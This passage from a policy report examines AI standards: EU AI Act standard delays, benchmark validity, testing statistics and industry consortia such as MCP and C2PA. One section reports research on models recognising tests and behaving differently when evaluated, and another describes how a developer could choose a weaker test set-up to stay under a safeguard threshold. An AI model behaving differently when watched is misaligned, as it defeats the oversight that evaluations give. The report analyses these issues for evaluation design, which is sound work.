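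According to the AEI article, Chinese specifications could also become the norm without a committee vote if enough countries buy Chinese AI systems and networks. SC 42's records do not cover exports, so they cannot rule this out. But American companies can gain influence in the same way, and the US Action Plan depends on this.

On the available evidence, China is a major participant in international standards but is not taking over the main AI committee. Its influence on surveillance standards at the ITU is a more credible worry. Barrett warns that Western governments could do damage by overreacting, for example by taking control of delegations that work well because engineers lead them. Helping those engineers attend would address the decline he found without that risk.

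### Countries with little voice

SC 42 had 75 national members in September 2025, 49 participating and 26 observing, and about a third came from developing countries. It had grown by about 15% in a year. But only one of the 19 posts went to a developing country other than China. Avashlin Moodley of South Africa holds that post, co-leading the group on natural language processing as the nominee of a partner committee on language.

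The parent committee is even less representative. The 27 participating members listed for its 2025 meeting include three African countries (Nigeria, South Africa and Zimbabwe) and two Latin American ones (Brazil and Ecuador). WAICO, by contrast, has 13 African members. It promises training and access to technology, so it understandably appeals to governments that have had little influence elsewhere.

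This disadvantage persists despite equal votes, because influence depends on taking part in the technical work. That takes money, paid time and enough expertise to give technical reasons for an objection. Büthe and Mattli point out that committees can overrule objections that lack such reasons. About half of the roughly 250 people at an SC 42 plenary now attend online, which reduces travel costs but not salary costs. Language is another obstacle, and Barrett suggests live translation for experts who do not speak English, French or Russian.

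The standards will still affect these countries. Büthe and Mattli noted in 2010 that large developing countries such as India and Brazil increasingly base regulations on international standards, and WTO rules encourage others to do the same. A speech recognition product could, for example, be certified using a test that omits African languages, yet work badly for most people in the country that buys it.

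Richer governments already pay for some training. Australia's foreign ministry has sponsored a two-year project to help South-East Asian countries use international standards for new technologies. Such projects are useful, but they teach countries to apply standards rather than help write them. Poorer countries would gain more influence than observer seats give them if a few of their experts were paid salaries for the full life of a standards project and some were appointed as editors.

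## Timelines: standards work against the pace of AI

The AI Act standards are late, and a standard can't protect anyone until companies can use it. The European Commission ordered the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In late October 2026, about 18 months after that deadline, only one had legal effect.

### The record so far

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then a second one, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set the second deadline at 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. The two bodies had little chance of meeting it, because none of the requested standards had yet reached public enquiry, and that stage alone took about 12 weeks for EN 18286, the quality management standard.

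| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission sends its first request |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report "significant delays" |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces its request |
| August 2025 | The second deadline passes |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures; the enquiry on EN 18286 opens |
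| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286; the EU postpones the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 |

According to Digital Policy Alert, Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited EN 18286 and took effect on 14 October 2026. The European Parliament's timeline, updated a week later, also dates the citation to October.

EN 18286 therefore took almost 41 months from request to citation. About 29 of those months passed before the enquiry opened, nine between the enquiry and publication, and three between publication and citation. This is fast for a European standard. The Commission puts the average at six years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

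The other requested standards are further behind. At its November 2025 plenary, JTC 21 presented a new calendar, and ETUC reported these plans for the following months:

| Subject | Plan at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Finish the draft by mid-December |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Open the enquiry on 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Open the enquiry on 11 February 2026 |
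| Conformity assessment | Open the enquiry by February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Issue a new draft before Christmas |
| Data quality, and bias | Issue working drafts by early 2026 |

In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed standards on nearly all of these subjects as under development. JTC 21 had split the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight into three parts, so the part numbers in older guides are outdated. Accuracy and robustness no longer had their own entry, though the list covers only major projects. In October, the European Parliament's timeline listed everything except EN 18286 as still in development. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, and will almost certainly miss that target too.

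EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to citation, which is a rough guide to how long other standards might take. A draft that entered enquiry in early December 2026 and moved at the same speed would be cited in late November 2027, days before the first high-risk rules apply. The Commission's request expires earlier, on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again.

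### Why the standards are late

The first timetable was unrealistic. The Commission sent its request while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, so the experts spent over a year writing standards for a law whose text could change. Once the Act was in force, they had about nine months until the deadline. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees had expected closer to five years.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 took up more than a year of the work on quality management. JTC 21 also declined to develop two other key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Working separately gave it more freedom to follow the Act, but meant it had to write more of the text itself.

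At the November 2025 plenary, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. This fits the work on datasets, where the working group was asking for more contributions, but it fits risk management less well. That group was still working through a backlog of requests for reconsideration and clarifying which organisations the standard applied to. A group in that position has plenty of contributors who disagree, and adding experts could produce even more comments. A 2025 working paper from the Council of the EU asked national standards bodies to submit high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus, which suggests that some comments did not meet that standard. The Commission set the deadlines, so it also has a reason to prefer the explanation about expertise.

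The Commission's checks also took time. ETUC reported that the cybersecurity group had already aligned its draft with those of the other groups when the Commission's comments led it to rewrite the text. The Commission now plans to assess every requested standard before it goes to enquiry. It told the Ombudsman that early involvement helps avoid rejections at the end, which used to be common. The extra time seems worthwhile, because a committee that learns of a fault after publication has to repeat much of the procedure.

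The standards also depend on each other. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 refers readers to an annex of the risk management standard for more on fundamental rights, but that standard was only a working draft. JTC 21 set up a forum to find gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms across its groups.

### Simcoe's study of commercial conflict

Commercial conflict may also delay standards. The best-known evidence is the economist Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012). It studies the IETF, the open group that develops Internet standards, between 1993 and 2003, when the Internet changed from a mainly academic network into a large business. The IETF took longer and longer to finish standards during those years, but the technology was also becoming more complicated, so Simcoe needed a way to separate the effect of commercial conflict from that of complexity.

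He compared the standards that IETF working groups produce with their other documents, which only inform readers or describe experiments and so give companies much less reason to fight. He measured how commercial each group was by comparing private-sector participation with academic participation. In the more commercial groups, standards took longer relative to the other documents. He concluded that conflicts over who would gain from a standard explained part of the slowdown.

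This design controls well for anything that slows all of a group's documents equally, such as an overworked editor. It is less good at separating obstruction from care, because engineers may examine a standard more closely when billions of devices will depend on it, and some of that extra time is well spent. The IETF writes interoperability standards, which can favour one company's technology over another's, whereas companies in JTC 21 are probably most concerned about the cost of compliance, on which they may often agree.

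Researchers could repeat the comparison in JTC 21, which writes both the requested standards and documents without legal effect. The committee published reports on data governance and conformity assessment in 2024, while its standards on the same subjects are still drafts. But the reports contain no requirements, so they are easier to agree on.

EN 18274, on the skills of professional AI ethicists, is a fairer comparison because it is a full standard that the Commission did not request. Its enquiry opened in September 2025, about six weeks before EN 18286's, and both standards were published by July 2026. The legal stakes therefore do not seem to have slowed EN 18286 much once its draft was public. Any delay they caused probably came in the 29 months before. One pair of standards is very little evidence, though, and a proper study would need the dates and comments for every draft.

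### The emergency measures of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until it had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. In mid-October, they added small drafting groups for six delayed drafts and the option to skip the Formal Vote.

The small groups address the bigger problem, since most of the time on EN 18286 went into drafting. Skipping the Formal Vote saves only about two months and has a serious drawback. CEN-CENELEC said that when the vote is skipped, JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. The enquiry is the only stage at which anyone in a member country can comment. If a patients' group found a gap in a draft, that gap could remain in the version that gives companies a presumption of conformity.

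CEN-CENELEC promised that JTC 21 would start preparing the next version immediately after publication. It also said it had consulted the four recognised stakeholder organisations, but did not say whether they agreed.

ETUC's newsletter does not detail the concerns some JTC 21 experts raised, but an expert outside a small group would have good reason to worry about seeing a text only when little time was left to change it.

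JTC 21 probably did not skip the vote on EN 18286. The catalogue record at iTeh Standards suggests this and the standard's wording supports it, though CEN-CENELEC does not seem to have confirmed it publicly. The scope in the 2025 draft covered organisations that provide AI systems. The catalogue's later description adds that the standard is mainly for those offering high-risk systems, and no longer mentions "improvement" of the quality management system. The committee seems to have revised the text after the enquiry, which would normally make a vote necessary. If the vote was held, the first AI Act standard went through the full procedure, and it is not yet known how much time skipping the vote can save.

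The freeze on new projects is easier to defend, because a committee short of experts should finish what it has started. But the freeze makes it hard for the committee to take on subjects that have become important since 2023, such as AI agents, unless the Commission asks it to.

### How the delay moved the law

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed applying them only once standards and other support were available. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

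The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first rules would have applied. Until then, a careful company had to prepare for both the original and the postponed dates.

The European Union said that late standards, together with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies could in principle have complied without the standards, but it would have taken more work.

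The postponement disadvantages the people these systems assess. A job applicant will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection against a badly designed hiring system, though existing discrimination law still applies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also criticises the change, but for a different reason. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has delayed the requirements without fixing this.

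Fixed dates are better than the Commission's proposal to link the dates to standards. Under that proposal, a company that wanted to delay the rules would have gained from every month of disagreement in JTC 21. Some of that incentive remains, because legislators have now shown that they will move a deadline when standards are missing.

### AI progress in the same months

AI changed a great deal while EN 18286 went from public draft to citation. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% that month, as the enquiry on EN 18286 was opening. In November 2026, less than four weeks after the citation took effect, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for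 its model Claude Fable 5.2. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%.

In 13 months, agents went from failing almost every project to completing about two in five. The index measures what agents can do, not how safe they are or how quickly companies adopt them. It is also a poor guide to some high-risk systems, such as a conventional credit scoring model, which may hardly have changed.

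The progress does not make EN 18286 obsolete either, because a company that sells hiring software still needs clear responsibilities, test records and a way to report serious incidents, whichever model it uses. A standard on human oversight is more likely to become outdated. A recruiter can review a ranked list before acting on it, but that check does not work well for an agent that contacts and interviews hundreds of candidates in a day.

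The international committee, SC 42, has also had trouble keeping up. It published its standard on AI terminology in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ETUC reported in December 2025 that national bodies had approved an amendment on generative AI, with comments still to resolve. A further amendment, on agents, was only planned by then. In July 2026 SC 42's guidance on the risks of generative AI was still in development. Vocabulary and guidance documents like these should be among the easier ones to agree on.

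According to the European Parliament's timeline, as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, the type behind both chatbots and agents.

### Ways to write standards faster

On 7 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the one from 2012. When it collected views in mid-2025, it received 200 contributions, mostly from business associations, according to ETUC (2025). Adach, writing for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, says one problem with the 2012 regulation is that it adapts poorly to fast-moving software. The Commission estimates that its proposals would cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four.

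Four years would still be too slow for AI. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years and was still late. A standard that took four years from May 2023 would arrive in May 2027, nine months after the original date for the high-risk rules. The Parliament and the Council also have to agree on the proposal, so the proposal will probably come too late for most of the current AI standards.

Some of the measures could save more time than the average suggests. According to EUbusiness, the Commission would set clearer deadlines, make more use of specifications written elsewhere, and let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. These changes would help most where good specifications already exist, such as for log formats or security controls, and less with bias or acceptable risk, where the obstacle is disagreement. Outside specifications may also come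 from groups that a few companies control, so the promised safeguards matter. Common specifications would remain a fallback, and they raise the legitimacy questions already discussed.

The proposal would also let companies use interim documents to support conformity before the full standard is ready, which could give them something to work with a year or two earlier. The risk is that an interim document becomes permanent in practice, because companies that have built their procedures around it will resist changes.

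JTC 21 has tried a much weaker kind of interim document, a technical report on how the AI Act standards fit together. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as purely informative, with no requirements and no presumption of conformity. The report was meant to make up for late standards, but it has also been delayed. JTC 21 expected the report's enquiry in early 2026, but the report was still in development that July. Companies can probably learn more from the enquiry drafts of the standards.

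In 2025, NIST began trying a different approach, which it calls "zero drafts". NIST staff collect views from anyone interested, write a preliminary text, and offer it to a standards body as a starting point. The first subjects included documentation of models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems. Zero drafts should shorten the slow early stage, when a committee has little or nothing on paper. They could also make the process fairer, because companies would supply fewer of the first drafts. But a zero draft does not settle disagreements, and if Simcoe is right, even a good one may not save much time when a committee has a lot of money at stake.

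The EU could copy the idea through the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which already helps review the drafts. But the Commission would then be judging a text its own staff had started, so a university or national measurement institute might be a better author.

Another remedy is to write standards that go out of date slowly. EN 18286 should last because it covers how a provider plans, tests, monitors and corrects its systems, whatever technology they contain. Since such a standard includes little about performance, a committee could keep the process in one document and put the tests in a shorter one that it revises every year.

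Updating a test document every year would be hard under current EU rules. The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, so each revision needs a new review before it gives a presumption of conformity. For EN 18286, the step from publication to citation alone took about three months. A yearly test document would need a quicker review limited to what had changed. It would also need a fixed date on which the old tests stop counting, so that companies could not keep using them for newer models.

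## Measurement experiments: is there a reliable test to standardise?

Keeping tests in a short document that a committee revises every year helps only if reliable tests exist. Researchers still disagree about how to measure many of the properties that people want AI standards to secure.

### What a testable requirement needs

Suppose a committee wants to require that an AI customer service agent does not leak personal data. It first has to define a leak, since people may disagree about whether telling a customer's husband when her parcel will arrive counts as one. It also needs a valid test, with tasks that resemble the situations in which leaks happen. Two laboratories that test the same agent should get about the same result. Finally, the committee needs a threshold, such as one leak in 10,000 conversations, and a reason for choosing it.

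China requires a model to refuse at least 95% of certain test questions. The threshold is clear, but it is less clear why answering up to 5% is acceptable, or whether the questions are worded like users' real requests.

Some properties may never meet all four conditions. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a future standard on AI testing defines a test as a strictly specified, repeatable way to determine measurable characteristics. It also says that some objectives cannot become testable criteria.

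### Whether benchmarks measure the right thing

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its designers say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) published the largest review of it for language models, *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected and coded 445 papers that each introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with a scoring rule.

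Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, which measure properties such as "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

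These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when they coded 46 of the papers twice (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A test may also be good even if the paper describing it offers no evidence of validity. The sample leaves out tests that companies and governments run privately, and it ends in 2024. It still suggests that a committee would find few safety tests in the research literature that it could adopt without further work. Benchmarks made by industry groups need the same checks.

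Bean and colleagues give an example of how a test can mislead. Some mathematics exams forbid calculators, so they use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on such an exam does not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A leak test made only of polite, straightforward requests would have a similar fault.

Even a valid benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. NIST's *New Report*, on a statistical study from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST compared the two using results from 22 models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population. A provider that narrowly passes a fixed set of questions might therefore fail another, equally fair set.

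### Whether laboratories agree

A network of government AI institutes ran three joint exercises in testing models between late 2024 and July 2025. Its ten members include the US, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU.

In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three public benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. NIST acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish good models, but the aim was to learn how to run a joint test. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, lists the need to align methods as one of the results.

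The second exercise covered two models and ten languages, and used more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 cybersecurity tasks for agents. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that it had no standardised rubrics for grading the answers. Korea's summary adds that grading was inherently subjective, translation was imperfect and automatic scoring was limited.

The third exercise tested two models as agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversations. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cautions that the two exercises used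 different models, topics and amounts of data. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a standard should not rely on conversational tests to approve an agent.

A committee would also need to know how much results vary when several laboratories test the same version of a model on the same tasks with the same settings. The first exercise had roughly this design but used easy benchmarks that did not measure safety. The later ones changed the models and tasks, so they are weak evidence of whether one laboratory could reproduce another's safety result.

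Test results are likely to differ for several reasons. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), the same underlying model can have materially different capabilities when served by different cloud providers. A model's answers also vary between runs, even with the randomness setting at zero. If another AI model grades the answers, as is now common, the grader adds errors of its own.

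An average score can hide this variation. In NIST's study, a set of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic questions, but they answered the individual table questions more consistently. Similarly, two agents could have the same leak rate, but one that always leaks in one kind of conversation is easier to fix than one that leaks unpredictably. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked NIST to make reliability an objective of evaluation alongside accuracy.

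### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of set-up

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored on how efficiently a model plays compared with a human baseline. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar gap, scoring 99.9% with the adapted set-up and 62.7% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

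Much of the difference comes from memory. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

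OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its own products do. It has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the argument is sound if the aim is to predict what customers will get. ARC Prize prefers a common, minimal set-up because it allows a fair comparison between companies. ARC Prize now publishes results from both set-ups.

No simple correction would convert a score from the standard set-up into one from the adapted set-up. Depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard set-up and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapted one.

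In a test for a dangerous capability, such as hacking, the developer would have the opposite incentive, because a low score would make the model look safer. Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80%. With a gap like GPT-6.2 Astra's, a developer could avoid the safeguards by testing with the generic set-up, even though customers could get the full performance. A test for dangerous capabilities should therefore use the strongest set-up that a skilled user could reasonably build. A leak test should use the set-up in which the company sells the agent. A committee has to choose the set-up separately for each test.

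### Models that recognise tests

Fixing the set-up does not help if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then.

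A model can also register the difference without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. In every one, the classifier separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. This shows that the models contain this information, but not that they act on it.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several of the experiments. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. This shows that a model can do so, but not that ordinary training produces the behaviour. They could also make the model behave during the test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity. Knecht and colleagues found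 that a reasoning model's statement that it is being tested has little effect on what it does. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a high recognition score does not by itself invalidate a result.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can also bias the result in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, points out that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A tester therefore cannot assume that the real failure rate is higher than the measured one.

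One outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A researcher can reasonably decline, but an assessor who must decide whether a product conforms to a standard needs a rule for such cases. Under the network's guidance, testers should report when a model's output mentions that it may be in a test, and discuss how this affects the result. According to the guidance, a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

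NIST launched a programme in 2026 that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a new question can still look like a test question. Hua's method needs access to the model's internals, which outside assessors often lack. The most practical remedy is probably to test models on tasks drawn from real use and monitor them after release.

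### How many clean trials are enough

Serious failures may be rare, and a test can miss a rare failure if it is too short. Suppose the customer service agent leaks nothing in 300 trials. If its true leak rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)^300. With a leak rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. The clean test therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence.

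For n clean trials, the upper bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this would still allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

If one trial produces a leak, the tester needs 473 trials instead of about 300 to support "below 1%". Millions of trials may be practical for short questions that a computer can grade, but not for agents that work for hours on each task. Forty agent tasks, the number in the network's second exercise, would support only "below about 7%" even if the agent passed them all.

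The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a tester writes 30 scenarios and translates each into ten languages. If the agent handles all ten versions of a scenario the same way, the 300 trials count as only about 30 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 10%.

Test recognition undermines both assumptions. If the agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its clean results have a common cause and reveal little about how it treats a real customer. If it recognised 90% of the trials, only about 30 of the 300 would be informative, and the tester would not know which ones.

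Changes in how people use a product cause a similar problem. Customers find new purposes for it, and attackers look for inputs that make it fail and share them. A failure rate measured in March may be a poor guide to the rate in June, even if the model has not changed. A test result therefore needs an expiry date, and the product needs a new test after any important change.

A committee also cannot decide from statistics alone which row of the table to require. That choice depends on how much harm a failure does and how much of that harm society will accept, which is hardest to judge for catastrophic risks.

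### Why committees turn to process

A committee without a trustworthy test still has to write something an assessor can check. The easiest solution is to require the provider to choose its own tests, give reasons and keep records, as many of the AI Act drafts do. NIST takes a similar approach in its outline, proposing a general framework because it judges that the field is moving too fast to standardise specific methods. In August 2026 NIST also published a draft four-stage method to help organisations build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

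Tests can also stop being useful within months. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% before the end of the same year. EN 18286 took almost 41 months from request to citation, so a pass mark written into a similar standard could be meaningless by the time the standard had legal effect.

A lack of reliable tests is a more innocent explanation for process standards than lobbying, but the two can reinforce each other, because a company that does not want a threshold can often say truthfully that no test would support one. This argument is weaker for some subjects than others. An assessor can already check whether a system keeps complete logs, or measure its error rate on a well-defined task such as matching two photographs. Committees should therefore have to justify the lack of a test separately for each requirement.

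### Reporting and test procedure first

A committee can standardise how people run and report tests before it agrees on which tests to require. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing advanced models, began this work with a draft on automated benchmarks, which it announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that, under the draft, testers should document what they are trying to measure, whether the benchmark measures it directly or only by proxy, and how uncertain the result is. They should also avoid claims that go beyond what the test covered.

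Agreement on such matters can come fairly quickly. NIST reported a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluation from a network meeting in December 2025, and the network completed its best practice document the following July. The document tells testers to tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another set they have not seen. It also tells them to keep full logs and record the model version, the cloud provider and the settings. With that information, a second laboratory can repeat the test, and a reader can see whether a score came from a generic set-up or an adapted one.

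The network reached agreement partly because it left out the most difficult subjects. Its guidance mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, attempts to break its safeguards, most of the problems specific to testing agents, and the interpretation of results. Many of the most important safety questions are in these areas.

NIST has started on one of the gaps. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about uplift. Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something compared with, say, using an internet search. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

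A developer could follow all of this guidance and still publish an excellent report on a test that measures the wrong thing, and the guidance is voluntary. But a standards committee could turn much of it into requirements that an assessor can check in an afternoon, such as whether the report gives the number of trials, the confidence interval and the full set-up. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models already moves in this direction by requiring model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, according to the network's document.

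A committee could also require providers to run enough trials to support the failure rates they claim, without setting a maximum rate itself. A provider that advertised fewer than one leak in 10,000 conversations would then need about 30,000 independent trials under realistic conditions without a leak, or have to make a weaker claim.

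## Case studies: industry consortia and informal standards

Companies that want a common file format, benchmark or safety procedure can write one themselves through a consortium while formal committees are still arguing over tests and definitions. Each consortium sets its own rules, and four of the best-known in AI differ greatly in whom they admit and who makes the decisions.

| Consortium | Members | Who decides | What outsiders can do |
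|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | 305 organisations | Mainly eight top-tier companies, with engineers deciding technical details | Watch committee meetings, propose changes |
| C2PA | Technology and media companies, some non-profits | A steering committee of leading members | Read and comment on drafts in a public repository |
| MLCommons (AILuminate) | Companies, academics, civil society groups | A working group | Apply to join the working group |
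| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI developers | A board with one person from each | Attend expert meetings if invited |

### The Model Context Protocol

An AI agent is more useful if it can read a calendar or search a company's database. Developers used to write a separate connection for almost every combination of AI product and outside service. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared method for making these connections, and let anyone use it for free. The owner of a database sets up a server that lists what an agent can do with the database, and any product that supports MCP can then connect to it.

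OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, adopted MCP in March 2025. By December, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot also supported it, and developers had created over 10,000 MCP servers, according to SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation to be new home for MCP*. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic handed the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The other founding contributors were Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The handover presumably reassured companies that did not want to depend on a competitor's protocol.

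The first official extension, which lets tools show forms and dashboards inside a chat, came seven weeks later. David Nalley, who works for Amazon Web Services and chairs the Agentic AI Foundation's board, reported in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together. In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers, the engineers who look after the specification, released what the foundation calls the protocol's largest change since launch. Servers no longer have to keep track of each session, which makes it easier to serve many users at once.

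MCP therefore went from one company's release to shared governance in just over a year, while EN 18286 took about 29 months to get from the Commission's request to a public draft. The comparison favors MCP, because Anthropic had designed a working protocol before that year began and needed nobody's agreement to publish it. An early lead also helped MCP, as it did TCP/IP. MCP succeeded, whereas IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol lasted only a few months before its developers merged it into Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google had started. Failed consortia tend to leave little to study, so published cases probably make consortia as a whole look faster and more successful than they are.

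MCP was developed quickly, and its security suffered. The first version had no framework for authorisation (checking what a user has allowed an agent to do), and the maintainers added one in March 2025. Almost a year later, Nalley acknowledged that attackers could still trick users into granting access, because MCP connects agents and servers that have no prior relationship. A formal committee might have found the problem before publication, but it might still be drafting the standard.

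The foundation has 305 members, but they do not share control equally. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's fee list, Platinum membership costs $350,000 and guarantees a seat on the board, but all eight places are taken. Gold members pay $200,000 and compete for a shared seat. Universities, non-profits and public bodies can join free as Associates but cannot vote. NIST joined as an Associate in 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

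Each Platinum member also appoints one person to the Technical Committee, which decides on new projects. Under the Agentic AI Foundation's rules for proposals, a project needs the votes of a majority of all committee members (at least five of the eight) and then the board's approval. According to Surtani (2026), the foundation added an entry stage for early projects in September 2026 because its old requirement of wide use in production excluded the newest work.

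The foundation gave competitors legal security more quickly than it gave them technical control over MCP. Its board does not write MCP, and the Linux Foundation told The Stack that maintainers and steering committees make the technical decisions and that no single member can steer a project. But under the governance model MCP adopted in 2025, its lead maintainers, the two engineers who created it at Anthropic, could veto the other maintainers' decisions.

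### Content Credentials

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021. Its specification, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record to an image or video that can show which camera or AI model produced it and any later edits. The signature identifies who vouches for the record, and a code computed from the file reveals changes made after signing. A picture with a valid record can still mislead, since someone can stage a scene in front of a camera. A missing record proves nothing about a file, because many ordinary files never had one and anyone can remove it.

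C2PA published version 1.0 of its standard in January 2022, 11 months after its founding, and had reached version 2.3 by February 2026. A steering committee leads the work, and companies can move up to it, as TikTok did in July 2026. Outsiders can follow the text in a public repository, according to Dublin Core. WITNESS, a human rights group, joined as a member and helped lead the work on threats and harms, such as the risk that a record could expose someone who filmed police violence. That is a larger role than most civil society groups have in JTC 21.

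C2PA reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials. That number indicates broad interest, but it does not measure how many images still have a record when people see them on social media. The specification sets requirements for the software that creates and checks records, but it does not define how companies put those requirements into practice (C2PA, 2025). A platform can therefore ignore the records without breaking any rule, a gap similar to the one in Do Not Track.

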